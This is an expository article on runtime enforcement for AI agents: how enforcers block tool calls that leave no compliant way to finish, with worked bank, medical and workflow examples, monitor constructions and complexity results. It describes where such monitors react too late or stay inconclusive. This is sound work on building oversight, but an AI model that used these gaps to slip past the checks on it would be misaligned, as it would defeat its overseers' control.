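# Blocking an AI agent's action when every continuation would break the policy

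## How can an action that breaks no rule make a violation certain?

Runtime enforcement checks a program's actions against a policy while the program runs, and blocks any action the policy rules out before it takes effect. Firewalls and operating system access controls work this way, and developers now apply the same technique to AI agents. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe an agent as a large language model paired with tools, which are functions that gather information (reading an email) or have side effects (making a bank transfer). A control program called the harness repeatedly passes the model the task and the history so far, and the model either proposes the next tool call or signals that the task is complete. An enforcer receives each proposed call before it runs, and either allows or blocks it.

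A trace is the sequence of actions and observed events in one session. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) includes user messages, the model's messages, tool calls and tool results in the trace, but excludes the model's internal reasoning, which its monitors do not observe. While a session is running, the prefix is the trace so far with the newly proposed action added at the end. A policy is a set of allowed complete traces. People usually write it as rules about the order of actions, and those rules determine which complete sessions are acceptable.

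The order of an agent's calls matters because harm is rarely visible in any single call. In one example from Kekatos and colleagues, a deletion is dangerous because no one approved it. An enforcer that keeps a record of the session can catch that. A harder case is a step that is acceptable given everything before it but leaves no acceptable way to finish.

### The security automaton

The classic enforcer is the security automaton, which Schneider proposed for ordinary software in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier date the field of runtime enforcement from that work in *What can You Verify and Enforce at Runtime?* (2010). An automaton is a set of states joined by labelled arrows. It reads one action at a time and follows the arrow labelled with that action. Schneider's first example forbids sending messages after reading a file. It has two states, "no file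 read" and "file read". Reading a file moves the automaton from the first state to the second, which has no arrow for sending.

The enforcer gives the automaton each step the program is about to take. If the automaton has an arrow for that step, the step runs and the automaton follows the arrow; otherwise, the enforcer terminates the program. Schneider restricts the enforcer to what it can observe of the steps taken so far, so it has no information about what the program will do later or might have done instead.

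Rules for AI agents often have a similar structure. In AgentSpec, a rule language from Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), each rule consists of a trigger, a check and an enforcement. One rule fires before a money transfer, checks whether the recipient is outside the family, and if so asks the user to confirm. The check can use the trajectory so far, and a separate trigger fires when the agent finishes its task. But each rule concerns the pending action and doesn't test what could follow it.

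It is often enough to block the action that would itself break the rule. Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on a simulated household robot whose plan was to fill a mug with water, find a laptop and pour the water on it. Their rule applies just before the robot pours, which is early enough because the robot can still put the mug down. With the rules on, the robot completed no hazardous tasks in any of ten categories, while its success on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%.

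### Two rules and five states

Late blocking works less well when an earlier step has left the agent no way to comply with the policy. Suppose an agent handles complaints at a bank under two rules.

Rule A: once the agent opens a case, it must send a report to an outside regulator before the session ends.

Rule B: after the agent reads a confidential file, it may send nothing outside.

Rule A is an obligation, a rule that something must happen later. Rule B is Schneider's example almost word for word. To keep things small, let the report be the only outside message the agent can send, and let one report cover every case open at the time. Five states are then enough to follow any session:

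| State | Agent opens a case | Agent sends the report | Agent reads the file | Session ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear (nothing owed, nothing read) | pending | clear | read | compliant |
| pending (report owed) | pending | clear | trap | breach of Rule A |
| read (file read, no report owed) | trap | breach of Rule B | read | compliant |
| trap (report owed, file read) | trap | breach of Rule B | trap | breach of Rule A |
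| breach (a rule is broken) | breach | breach | breach | breach |

Every session starts in the clear state. Suppose the agent then opens a case and reads a file. Opening the case breaks no rule, because Rule A's deadline is the end of the session. Reading the file breaks no rule either, because Rule B restricts only what comes after the reading. But the agent is now in the trap state, where sending the report breaks Rule B and ending the session without sending it breaks Rule A. Opening more cases or reading more files leaves the agent in that state. The order "open, send, read" breaks neither rule, because the agent sends the report while sending is still permitted and the session can end in the read state.

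Checking the rules one at a time misses this. Under Rule A alone, no prefix is hopeless, because the agent can always still send a report. Under Rule B alone, a prefix is hopeless only once the agent has sent a message after a reading. "Open, read" is therefore hopeless only when both rules apply.

Each rule is sensible on its own, and different people may well have written them, though perhaps Rule B should have exempted the regulator. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis et al., 2020) works through a very similar case from an ordinary ticket-booking process. A customer who pays must eventually get a ticket, and a cancelled registration and a ticket exclude each other. The customer pays, accepts the terms and cancels. Each rule had its own monitor, and a further monitor checked all the rules combined. When the customer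 cancelled, no single-rule monitor changed its verdict, but the combined monitor moved at once to permanent violation. The rule that payment leads to a ticket counted as broken only when the session closed without one. *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (2014) uses the term "early detection" for finding violations that are not yet in the trace but that nobody can now avoid.

### Two enforcers on the same session

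Let the agent propose to open a case, read the file, send the report and finish.

A reactive enforcer blocks an action only when that action itself breaks a rule. It lets the agent open the case and read the file, then blocks the report because Rule B forbids it. The agent now has an open case that it cannot close without breaking a rule. If the enforcer then terminates the program, as Schneider's does, it ends the session with the report unsent and so causes the violation of Rule A.

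AgentSpec's remedies also fail in the trap state. Its "stop" replaces the pending action with finishing, which breaks Rule A. A rule that automatically sends the missing report at the finish would break Rule B. Asking the model to reconsider doesn't help because no better action exists. An AgentSpec rule that checks for an unreported case before a confidential reading would work, but somebody has to notice the conflict beforehand and write the rule by hand.

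An anticipatory enforcer blocks an action because of what could or would have to follow it. Here it lets the agent open the case but blocks the reading. The agent is still in the pending state, where it can send the report, and after that the enforcer allows the same reading. Blocking this early only changes the order of the agent's actions. If the block comes after the reading, the session can no longer comply, because the agent cannot undo the reading.

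By blocking the report so late, the reactive enforcer breaks Rule A to uphold Rule B, though nobody decided that confidentiality matters more than reporting. Alman, Maggi and colleagues (2021), in *Monitoring Hybrid Process Specifications with Conflict Management*, make that decision explicit in a medical case. A patient has both a peptic ulcer and a blood clot. The ulcer guideline calls for amoxicillin if a test for the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* is positive, the clot guideline offers warfarin as one of three treatments, and a safety rule forbids combining the two drugs. If the test is positive and warfarin has been chosen, at least one of these rules must be broken. Alman and colleagues assign a penalty to breaking each rule. The penalty is highest for combining the drugs, which risks serious bleeding, and lower for departing from the clot guideline, since other anticoagulants exist.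 Their monitor then recommends the next steps that keep the total penalty lowest. A system that acts too late to prevent a conflict needs a similar way to rank violations, because otherwise it enforces whichever rule happens to come up first.

The enforcer blocks the read because the policy accepts no session that begins with "open, read", whatever the agent intends. It doesn't need to predict what the agent will do, so it stays within Schneider's limits. Removing the arrows into trap and breach from the table leaves an ordinary security automaton.

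Sapien, the engine that Tiffany and colleagues built at Google, applies a test of this form to current agents. It permits a call only if the session so far, with that call added, is a valid prefix of some sequence that the policy admits. Its policies are expressions that describe permitted sequences directly. In that notation the whole two-rule example comes to

`(send + open⁺ . send)* . read*`

where the plus sign between terms means a choice, the raised plus means one or more times, the dot means "then" and the star means any number of times. In words: the agent may send reports freely, must follow any run of openings with a report, and may read confidential files only after all of that. No sequence of this form begins with "open, read", so Sapien would deny the reading. The test covers the order of calls. Conditions on a later call's arguments, such as a payment having to match an invoice,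 come up only when the agent proposes that call, so a session can still reach a step for which no argument is acceptable.

When Sapien denies a call, it returns the reason to the agent, which can then try something else. The early block is useful only if the agent goes on to send the report. An anticipatory enforcer keeps a compliant finish available, but it cannot make the agent take it. Tiffany and colleagues state that their system prevents unauthorised calls but does not guarantee progress, because an agent that stops working makes no call to deny. Schneider found the same limit in an example from electronic commerce. His automaton can prevent a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except deliver the service, but it cannot prevent the seller from doing nothing.

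### Bad prefixes, dead states and traps

Blocking an action early relies on the standard concept of a bad prefix, which *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2010) defines as a finite sequence that no continuation can turn into an allowed one. For example, if the only allowed sequences are all zeros forever and all ones forever, any finite sequence containing both a zero and a one is a bad prefix. Every extension of a bad prefix is also bad, so it is useful to find the minimal bad prefix, which has no shorter bad prefix inside it. Its last step is the one that makes a violation certain.

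Kupferman and Vardi consider systems that run for ever, whereas agent sessions end. De Giacomo and colleagues give the version for finite traces, under the name "necessarily bad prefixes". Let P be the policy, let u be a prefix, and let uv be the trace that results when the actions v follow u. Then

u is a bad prefix of P if uv ∉ P for every finite v, including the empty one.

The empty v stands for stopping right away. A v that puts the trace inside the policy is a compliant completion, so a bad prefix is a prefix with no compliant completion. The change from infinite to finite traces matters for the bank's agent. If sessions could run forever, the agent could open a case, read the file and then keep reading without ever breaking either rule. Reading the file makes a violation certain only because the session has to end.

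In the example, three prefixes of two actions are minimal bad prefixes: "open, read", "read, open" and "read, send". The longer prefix "open, read, send" is bad but not minimal, and the reactive enforcer steps in there, one action too late. With "read, send", the two enforcers behave identically because the action that makes a violation certain also breaks a rule.

In the automaton, a bad prefix is one that leads to a dead state, from which no path reaches a compliant end. Trap and breach are both dead states, and an enforcer can find such states by searching the arrows before the session starts. A trap state is a dead state that the agent enters before it has broken any rule. Anticipatory enforcement stops the agent sooner than reactive enforcement would only when the agent is about to enter a trap. The literature uses the word more loosely. De Giacomo and colleagues apply "trap state" to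 any state with no path to an accepting one, which would include breach, and Kupferman and Vardi use "trap" for a set of bad prefixes large enough to catch every violation.

Kupferman and Vardi point out that it is not always obvious why a prefix is bad. In one of their formulas, whenever a condition p fails, another condition q must be both true and false at the next step. A single moment without p is therefore a bad prefix, but a reader has to notice the contradiction to see why. The reason for blocking "open, read" is similarly hard to see. Telling the agent only that it may not read the file would be misleading, since it may read the file a moment later. A helpful denial would name both rules and mention that the report has to go first.

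### Certain, possible and likely violations

Three different claims can lie behind the statement that an action "leads to" a violation, and they justify very different blocks.

One ground for blocking an action is that every continuation would violate the policy. The sequence of actions up to that point is then called a bad prefix, and whether a sequence is one depends only on the rules. Blocking on this ground can never be over-blocking, which means stopping an action that would have led to a compliant end, because no compliant end was possible. But if the policy itself contains a mistake, this kind of blocking can still stop legitimate work. Tiffany and colleagues found that Sapien wrongly blocked work when the policy expected a hotel called "London Luxury Hotel" and the database listed "London Luxury". On AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 short office and banking tasks, agents under Sapien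 completed between one and five fewer tasks than agents with no policy.

The claim that some continuation violates the policy (uv ∉ P for at least one v) is much weaker, and it holds almost everywhere. Even in the clear state, before doing anything, the agent could read the file and then send a message. An enforcer that blocked whenever a violation was possible would block every action in the example.

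A related mistake is to block an action whenever the rules are not satisfied at that moment. Falcone and colleagues separate what is "currently" true of a sequence from what its continuations allow. In the pending state, Rule A would be broken if the session stopped, but one report would satisfy it. Schneider's conditions, however, require the enforcer to forbid any prefix that would be a violation if the program halted there, since a program might halt at any moment. Under those conditions, an agent subject to Rule A could never open a case.

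In the medical example, if the doctors choose warfarin before the test result arrives, a violation is possible but still avoidable, because only a positive result would call for amoxicillin, which conflicts with warfarin. A positive result then makes the violation certain, and nobody can block a test result. If the positive result had come first, choosing warfarin would have made the violation certain, and a monitor could have warned against that choice in time.

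Whether a violation is likely, rather than certain, depends on the agent as well as the rules. Of two agents in the pending state, one might always file its report promptly and the other might forget nine times out of ten. The automaton doesn't distinguish between them, because both can still comply. Anyone responsible for the forgetful agent might still want to step in when it opens a case, which would require an estimate of how that agent behaves. The enforcer could then act before a violation is certain, but it would lose the guarantee against over-blocking, because the forgetful agent would have filed its report one time in ten.

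## Which policies can leave an agent with no compliant way to finish?

The bank's agent gets stuck because Rule A makes stopping a violation. Without Rule A, it could read the confidential file, lose permission to send anything outside, and stop there without breaking the policy. An agent subject only to prohibitions can usually comply by taking no further action, and a short proof shows exactly when this holds.

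### When stopping is always an option

A rule is prefix-closed if it allows every prefix of each trace it allows. Rule B is prefix-closed, because cutting a session short cannot put a message after a reading. Rule A is not, because it allows "open, send" but not "open" alone.

A policy has no trap states if every rule in it is prefix-closed, the agent may stop after any action, and the enforcer can block every event.

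- If u breaks no rule, it satisfies the whole policy as it stands. The agent can stop there, so the empty continuation is a compliant completion and u is not a bad prefix.
- If u breaks a rule, no continuation v can repair it. If uv were in P, the broken rule would allow uv and therefore also its prefix u, which it does not.

So u is a bad prefix of P if and only if u ∉ P. In every dead state, the agent has already broken a rule.

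In this case, searching every possible future would slow the enforcer down without changing its decisions. The session starts from the empty trace, which P allows if it allows anything at all. When the agent proposes an action, a reactive enforcer checks whether the trace with that action added is still in P. If it is, the action runs. If it isn't, the enforcer blocks the action, and the agent may stop with the trace it already has.

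The proof needs all three conditions. If an agent isn't free to stop, two prohibitions can trap it. For example, a fixed-wing drone might be forbidden to fly over a school or land on a road. If it turns into a street too narrow to turn around in, with a school at the far end, it has broken neither rule but will soon have to break one, because it cannot stop in mid-air. If the enforcer can't block some event, such as a tool's result, that event alone could make the trace violate the policy.

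Each rule has to be prefix-closed, even if the combined policy already is. If Rule A is combined with a flat ban on outside messages, the only sessions that satisfy both are those in which the agent opens no case and sends no outside messages, and that set is prefix-closed. But an enforcer that checks the rules one at a time would let the agent open a case, since Rule A permits it and the ban doesn't cover it, and the agent could then no longer satisfy both rules.

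Maggi, Westergaard and colleagues (2011), in *Runtime Verification of LTL-Based Declarative Process Models*, state a closely related result for sets of business rules. If the rules can no longer all be satisfied together, although each could still be satisfied on its own, then at least one is currently unmet. As in the proof, this is because a session that satisfied every rule as it stood could end there. A trap on a session that is free to stop therefore always involves an outstanding obligation.

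Schneider's conditions, which Basin (2012) summarises as allowing nothing bad on any prefix of a satisfying trace, exclude obligations. They therefore also exclude traps, where every continuation would break the policy. This helps explain why the classical theory of enforcement had little use for looking ahead.

### Obligations that the agent can no longer meet

An agent is trapped when it has an obligation and something else blocks every way of meeting it. Specialists in concurrent programs call a specification machine-closed if every finite run that obeys its prohibitions can continue in a way that also meets its obligations. *Comments on Safety and Liveness from a Methodological Point of View* argues that specifications without this property are likely to arise in any approach that handles obligations to do something eventually.

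The most common cause is a prohibition that rules out what an obligation requires, as in the bank example. Maggi and colleagues found the same pattern in rules for monitoring ships. One rule says that a ship that moors must use its engine at some time before or after, because the harbour lets only ships with engines moor. Another says that a ship may travel by engine or by sail, but not both. If a ship that hasn't yet used its engine moors and then leaves under sail, the first rule still requires it to use the engine, but the second now forbids it. Neither rule is broken yet, and the ship could still satisfy each one if the other didn't exist.

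Maggi and colleagues call the rules responsible a conflicting set. These rules can no longer all be satisfied together, although none is permanently violated on its own, and removing any one of them makes the rest satisfiable again. For the ship, the set contains the mooring rule and the engine-or-sail rule, but not the draught rule. An enforcer could name exactly these rules in its denial message.

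Checking rules in pairs can miss conflicts among three or more. In the medical case from Alman and colleagues, two treatment guidelines call for different drugs, and a third rule bans combining them. Doctors can follow any two of these rules, but not all three.

A deadline can leave an agent with no compliant way to finish even when every required action remains permitted. Suppose an agent must send a report within two actions of opening a case, and the report first needs a draft and a lawyer's sign-off, which take one action each. If the agent opens the case before doing either, it needs three more actions and has only two. The rules allow it to open the case at that point, but doing so makes a violation unavoidable. The agent can comply by drafting the report, opening the case, getting the sign-off and then sending the report. If the report were due only by the end of the session, the agent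 could open the case first and prepare the report afterwards.

An agent can also have no compliant way to finish because it skipped a step that had to come first. Suppose a purchasing agent must pay for every order before the session ends, but may pay for an order only if it got a quote before placing it. Ordering without a quote breaks neither rule at that point, because payment isn't due yet and the quote rule restricts only payment. But getting a quote afterwards doesn't satisfy the quote rule, so the agent can't pay without breaking that rule, and ending the session without paying would break the other. An enforcer has to block the order until the agent has a quote.

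A policy's author can often remove such a trap by accepting another ending. If the purchasing agent may cancel an unpaid order, ordering without a quote wastes time but no longer traps the agent. De Giacomo and colleagues describe a related device, a compensation rule that takes effect once another rule is permanently violated. Alman and colleagues give a medical example: if a patient receives both drugs despite the ban, the warfarin should at least come after the amoxicillin. The policy's author has to decide whether a session that ends with such a remedy counts as compliant. If it does, an early block would stop work that could have ended acceptably.

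### When too few people are left

An agent may also run out of people who are allowed to do the remaining work. Researchers have studied this problem in workflows, which are business processes divided into tasks for different people. Many workflows rely on separation of duty, which splits a sensitive job so that nobody can commit fraud alone. Dos Santos and Ranise (2017) point out in *A Survey on Workflow Satisfiability, Resiliency, and Related Problems* that enforcing such rules can leave a workflow that nobody can complete.

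Suppose one person must prepare a payment and a different person must approve it. Alice may do either task, but Bob may only prepare. Alice asks to prepare the payment. She has permission, and no earlier action disqualifies her. The enforcer should still refuse her request, because nobody else may approve the payment if she prepares it. If Bob prepares it, Alice can approve it.

The rule that the two people must differ is prefix-closed, so it cannot create a trap by itself. Alice could prepare the payment and the process could stop there without breaking the rule. The trap arises only because the payment must also be completed. An enforcer that checks the access rules but not this requirement would let Alice go ahead, as would one that treats unfinished payments as acceptable.

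Bertino, Ferrari and Atluri (1999) use a tax refund as an example in *The Specification and Enforcement of Authorization Constraints in Workflow Management Systems*. One clerk prepares the cheque, two different managers decide whether to approve it, a third manager collects their decisions, and a second clerk issues or voids the cheque. A single refund therefore needs at least two clerks and three managers. Bertino and colleagues built a planner that works out possible assignments of people to tasks before the work starts, and revises them if, for example, a task fails. The revisions matter because some rules depend on earlier events. One rule bars a person from preparing the cheque after more than four failed attempts, so the number of eligible people can fall during the process.

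*Obstruction-Free Authorization Enforcement* (Basin, Burri and Karjoth, 2011) gives a banking example in which assessing a borrower's collateral involves five tasks. Only Alice and Dave may perform the fifth task, and whoever does it must not have performed any of the others. If Alice does the first task and Dave does the third and fourth, nobody can do the fifth. If Bob had done the third and fourth instead, Dave could still have done the fifth.

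Basin and colleagues aim to prevent a wider class of situations, which they call obstructions. A workflow is obstructed when it has a possible next task that nobody can perform without breaking the access rules. In their smallest example, task 1 leads to either task 2 or task 3. The first user may perform all three tasks, the second may perform only task 1, and different people must perform tasks 1 and 2. If the first user performs task 1, nobody can perform task 2, but the first user can still finish with task 3. Basin and colleagues would nevertheless bar the first user from task 1, because they want to keep every branch open.

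Whether that refusal is sensible depends on who chooses the branch. If the agent is free to choose task 3, a compliant ending exists and the refusal is over-blocking. If the customer's circumstances decide between the tasks, the workflow may well need task 2, and keeping it available is worth inconveniencing the first user. Basin and colleagues assume that the business cares which tasks get done but not who does them, so for them a refusal does little harm as long as someone else can do the task.

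Software agents can run into the same shortage. Alice and Bob could be two agents with different credentials, or the scarce resource could be an approval that works only once. An agent that uses its only approval on an optional purchase may be unable to finish if it later has to make a required purchase.

### How hard it is to check for enough people

It is easy to see whether two people can complete two tasks without breaking a workflow's rules, but the question is harder in general. Wang and Li prove in *Satisfiability and Resiliency in Workflow Systems* that this question, called the workflow satisfiability problem, is NP-complete. A proposed assignment of people to steps is easy to check, but no known method can always find a valid one, or show that none exists, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

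The problem remains NP-hard even if the only rules say who may perform each step and which pairs of steps need different people. Wang and Li show this using graph colouring, the problem of colouring the points of a network so that linked points differ. Each point becomes a step, each colour becomes a person, and each link becomes a rule that two steps need different people, so a valid assignment of people is a valid colouring. The result contradicted an earlier claim of a fast algorithm for another workflow model, and the algorithm's author confirmed to Wang and Li that it contained a bug.

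Real workflows are usually easier than this, because the colouring proof produces workflows with many more steps than people, while an office normally has more people than steps. Wang and Li therefore measure the difficulty separately for the number of steps, k, and the total size of the problem, n. If the only relations between performers are "different people" requirements, they can solve the problem in time proportional to kᵏ⁺¹n. They ignore any step that at least k people may perform, because the other steps can occupy at most k − 1 people, which always leaves someone free for it. They then search only the steps with fewer than k candidates, which have at most kᵏ combinations.

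For a workflow of five steps and a problem of size 1,000, the quicker check takes about 16 million operations, ignoring constant factors. Trying every assignment of people to steps would take about 5 billion billion, using Wang and Li's formula of knᵏ⁺¹. An enforcer can repeat the quicker check whenever someone asks to perform a step, by treating that step and all earlier ones as fixed and searching for people to do the rest.

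The shortcut also works for rules that require the same person for two steps, but not for arbitrary relations between people, such as "works in the same department" or "has no conflict of interest". With those, the problem is W[1]-hard, so a similar shortcut would also solve a large family of problems for which none is known. The check becomes harder still if people may drop out during the work. Wang and Li model this as a game in which one player removes people and the other has to keep assigning the remaining steps. They prove that deciding who wins is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in NP.

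Basin and colleagues also allow loops and branches. They prove that deciding whether an obstruction-free enforcer exists is NP-hard, but always possible when the workflow and the number of users are finite. Their exact method takes doubly exponential time in the number of users and rules, so they also offer approximations, including one that runs in polynomial time. Their basic approximation can miss an enforcer that exists, so an organisation relying on it might reject a workable process, but any assignment it finds will avoid obstruction. The polynomial version works well when there are many users and permissions are spread evenly among them. It is less useful when a few people hold all the authority, which is also when obstruction is most likely.

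### Obligations with no deadline

Some obligations never give an enforcer grounds to block anything. Rule A would never fall due for an agent that runs indefinitely, so a more useful rule is that every opened case must eventually receive a report. If a case has been open for a year, the agent could still send the report tomorrow, so the year of inaction is not a bad prefix. An endless run in which the agent never sends the report violates the rule, but no finite part of that run proves the violation.

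Rules of this kind are called liveness properties. Kupferman and Vardi, in *On Relative and Probabilistic Finite Counterability*, define them as properties with no bad prefixes, meaning that every finite sequence has some continuation that satisfies the property. An enforcer that blocks only when a violation is certain can never block an action because of such a rule alone, but it can when the rule is combined with a prohibition. With Rule B also in force, "open, read" is a bad prefix even if the run never ends.

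Other rules fall in between, because an enforcer can uphold only part of them. One of Kupferman and Vardi's examples allows any number of a's, then requires a b, and after that allows anything. For an agent, a could be looking up a record, b obtaining approval and c transferring money. If the agent transfers money before it has approval, no continuation can satisfy the rule, so an enforcer can block the transfer. An agent that looks up records for ever without obtaining approval also violates the rule, but the enforcer can't detect this at any point, because the agent could still obtain approval later.

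It can be hard to tell whether a rule has any bad prefixes. Kupferman and Vardi prove that this question is EXPSPACE-complete for rules in linear temporal logic, a standard notation built on operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". In the worst case, answering it takes memory that grows exponentially with the length of the rule. An earlier paper had placed the problem in an easier class, with a proof that Kupferman and Vardi found unconvincing. Deciding whether every violation has a bad prefix is an easier problem, which is PSPACE-complete.

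An enforcer can handle more policies if it can delay actions as well as block them. Falcone and colleagues describe edit automata, which can hold an action back and release it later. Such an enforcer could wait to open a case until the agent proposes the report, then release both actions in order, so no case would ever be open without a report. This works only if the agent can continue without the result of the delayed action. An enforcer can't usefully delay a file read, because the agent needs the contents to decide what to do next.

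## How does an enforcer work out that no compliant continuation is left?

In the bank example, a reader can find the trap by checking five rows of a table, but for a larger policy, a program has to find it. If the policy is a finite automaton, a simple search finds every dead state, with no false positives.

### Searching backwards from the compliant ends

The search needs an automaton in which each action leads from a state to exactly one next state, and a list of the states in which a session may end.

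1. Mark as live every state in which ending the session would comply with the policy.
2. Pick a live state that the search has not handled yet, and find every arrow leading into it. Mark the states where those arrows start as live too.
3. Repeat step 2 until no unhandled live state remains.
4. Mark every other state as dead.
5. While the session runs, keep track of the current state. When the agent proposes an action, look up the state it leads to, and refuse the action if that state is dead.

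Kupferman and Vardi use the same idea for systems that run forever. They turn a deterministic automaton for a policy into a detector of bad prefixes by marking the states from which the automaton accepts no continuation.

In the bank example, a session may end in the clear state or the read state, so the search starts by marking those two live. An arrow leads from pending to clear because sending the report fulfills the reporting obligation, so pending is live too. All other arrows into clear, read and pending start in states already marked live, so the search stops. The remaining states, trap and breach, are dead. From the live states, an enforcer using these marks blocks only three moves: reading the file while a report is pending, opening a case after reading the file, and sending a report after reading the file. These are the last steps of the three minimal bad prefixes.

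The marks are exact, because a state is live if and only if some path leads from it to a compliant end. An enforcer that starts in a live state never has to refuse everything, because each live state either is a compliant end or has an arrow to a live state that is closer to one. If the starting state is dead, no session can satisfy the policy, and the policy's author can find this out before deploying the agent. The search can also record which arrow made each state live. For the pending state, that arrow is "send the report", which the enforcer could include in its denial message.

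The search follows each arrow at most once, so its running time is proportional to the number of states and arrows. The bank's automaton has 15 arrows for actions, and the search follows six of them. After that, checking each proposed action takes one lookup.

The amount of computation becomes a problem when the automaton is large, and combining rules makes the automaton grow quickly. Rule A needs two states (report owed or not) and Rule B needs three (nothing read, file read, rule broken). Together they have six combinations, or five after merging the two in which Rule B is broken. Twenty unrelated rules with three states each could have about 3.5 billion combinations. Tracking each rule separately avoids this growth but misses traps that arise only when the rules are combined.

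### A monitor with three answers

People who write policies often use linear temporal logic and seldom draw automata. In this logic, G means "always", F means "eventually", X means "at the next step" and U means "until". In a run with no fixed end, Rule A becomes G(open → F send), which means that whenever the agent opens a case, it eventually sends a report. Rule B becomes G(read → G not-send).

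Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, give such a formula one of three values after each event. The value is true if every continuation satisfies the formula, false if none does, and inconclusive otherwise. In their C++ example, a program should not start a parallel thread before it has finished initialising, which is written as (not-spawn) U init. The value becomes permanently false if a thread starts too early, or permanently true if initialisation finishes first. Until then, it is inconclusive.

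The monitor returns "false" exactly when the trace is a bad prefix, so an enforcer can add the proposed action to the trace, run the monitor, and refuse the action if the result is false.

To build the monitor, Bauer and colleagues translate both the formula and its negation into Büchi automata, which read infinite sequences and accept those that can pass through an accepting state infinitely often. In each automaton, they find the states from which it can still accept some sequence. Because the sequences are infinite, these are the states that can reach a loop containing an accepting state, and finding them takes time proportional to the automaton's size. They then make both automata deterministic, run them side by side and merge equivalent states. The monitor outputs false when the formula's automaton can no longer accept any sequence, true when the negation's automaton can't, and inconclusive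 when both still can. Because agent sessions end, the backward search from compliant ends replaces the search for loops.

This monitor reports a violation at the earliest possible event if it computes the value correctly, because the definition gives the value false to every bad prefix, including the minimal ones.

Dong, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Impartial Anticipation in Runtime-Verification*, split this behaviour into two requirements:

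- **Impartiality:** a monitor must not output true or false while some continuation would lead to a different verdict.
- **Anticipation:** once every continuation leads to the same verdict, the monitor must output it.

An enforcer that isn't impartial over-blocks, and one that doesn't anticipate misses traps.

In the worst case, the monitor's size is doubly exponential in the formula's length, because translating the formula into a Büchi automaton can make it exponentially larger, and making that automaton deterministic can do so again. Ordinary rules seem to stay far below that limit. When Bauer and colleagues built monitors for a widely used collection of specification patterns, almost all had fewer than 100 states and transitions combined. Their implementation also avoids the second exponential increase by not building the deterministic automaton in advance. It tracks the set of states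 the original automaton could be in and updates that set after each event.

### Cheaper monitors that react too late

Some monitors need less computation because they look only for violations that the events so far fully explain. Kupferman and Vardi call such a sequence of events an informative prefix. To test for one, a monitor takes the negation of the rule, which describes a violation, and checks whether the trace already contains everything in that description.

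Whenever p fails, the formula G(p or (X q and X not-q)) requires q to both hold and fail at the next step. This is impossible, so the trace is a bad prefix as soon as p fails. The formula's negation describes a moment when p fails, followed by a step at which q either holds or fails. Any next step will meet that second condition, but the quick test doesn't include this reasoning, so it reports the violation one event late.

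More formally, a prefix of n events is informative if one can assign a set of requirements to each position so that three conditions hold. The set at the first position contains the negated rule. Each requirement is either met at its position or replaced by simpler requirements, some of which may pass to the next position. No requirements are left after event n. Checking this takes time proportional to the length of the trace times the length of the formula.

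On the bank's two rules, the test catches nothing that a reactive enforcer would miss. The agent can violate the rules by opening a case and never sending a report, or by reading the file and later sending something. While the session is running, no finite trace can show that the agent will never send a report, so only a trace with a read followed by a send is informative. The test therefore passes "open, read" and flags "open, read, send". If the agent keeps reading files instead of sending anything, the test never flags a violation.

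Kupferman and Vardi classify safety formulas, those for which every violation has a bad prefix, by how badly the test can fail. A safety formula is intentionally safe if all its bad prefixes are informative. It is accidentally safe if some are not, but every violating run eventually produces an informative one, as with the formula above. It is pathologically safe if some violating run never does. Kupferman and Vardi expect the accidental and pathological kinds to be rare, because such formulas contain redundancy. But Kupferman and Lampert, in *On the Construction of Fine Automata for Safety Properties*, report that formulas on which the simple constructions fail do occur in practice. Policies that combine rules by different authors seem a likely source, since nobody has checked how the rules interact.

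A tight automaton detects every bad prefix, while a fine automaton needs to detect only one bad prefix of each violating run. Suppose the only allowed run is an endless series of zeros. The first 1 makes a violation certain, but an automaton that waits for one more digit still counts as fine. This delay is harmless when engineers check a design before release, because any bad prefix proves that the design is faulty. But an enforcer that waits may respond only after the agent has read the file. Bauer and colleagues likewise argue that monitors should look for all bad prefixes, not just informative ones, so that they report as early as possible.

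Detecting every bad prefix can take many more states. Kupferman and Vardi show that a tight automaton for a safety formula of length n may need a number of states doubly exponential in n. The number is at most 2^(2^O(n)), and for some formulas it is at least 2^(2^Ω(√n)). They left open whether fine automata could always be much smaller, and Kupferman and Lampert proved that 2^O(n) states are always enough.

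One of Kupferman and Vardi's proofs explains part of this difference, and it translates easily into a rule for an agent. Suppose an agent may consult any of 20 reviewers, and the first time it submits a document, its next step must be to consult someone it hasn't consulted before. If it has already consulted all 20, submitting leaves it with no compliant next step. To refuse that submission, an automaton has to distinguish every possible set of consulted reviewers, and there are 2²⁰ of these, or about a million. To catch the violation one step later, a nondeterministic automaton needs only a few dozen states, because it can guess which reviewer the agent will repeat and watch for that one. An enforcer can avoid building the million states in advance by recording the current set with one bit for each reviewer.

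Deciding whether a prefix is bad is hard in the worst case, even without building an automaton. Bauer, Küster and Vegliach (2013) prove in *From propositional to first-order monitoring* that the problem is PSPACE-complete for linear temporal logic. Checking only whether the trace so far satisfies the formula is easier, taking time proportional to the product of their lengths.

The proof starts by writing the trace as a formula that states which event occurred at each step, and joining it to the policy with "and". The trace is a bad prefix exactly when no run satisfies the combined formula, and testing this is a known PSPACE problem. Conversely, checking whether a formula φ can be satisfied reduces to checking a prefix, because a trace of one arbitrary event is a bad prefix of Xφ exactly when no run satisfies φ.

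An enforcer could run this test from scratch for every proposed action, but the test would get slower as the session grew. A monitor built in advance avoids this slowdown. The hardness result describes how the computation grows with the formula's length, so it doesn't rule out fast checks for the short rules in most policies.

### Rules about amounts, names and files

So far, the agent has had a fixed list of actions, but real tool calls have arguments, such as an amount, a recipient or a file name. If the agent can reach only 50 files, the policy's author can treat reading each one as a separate action, and the backward search still works. If the possible values are unlimited, there may be no finite automaton to search.

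Dong and colleagues state that a program can compute anticipatory verdicts for a logic only if it can also decide whether any given formula in that logic is satisfiable. For many logics that describe data, no program can decide this for every formula. Bauer and colleagues (2013) show that monitoring is undecidable for a temporal logic they designed for rules about Android apps, such as which numbers an app may text. Their monitor is sound but incomplete, meaning that any verdict it gives is correct, but it can remain inconclusive after a violation has become certain. An enforcer that blocks only on a definite "false" would therefore miss some cases where no compliant continuation is left, but it would never block while one remained.

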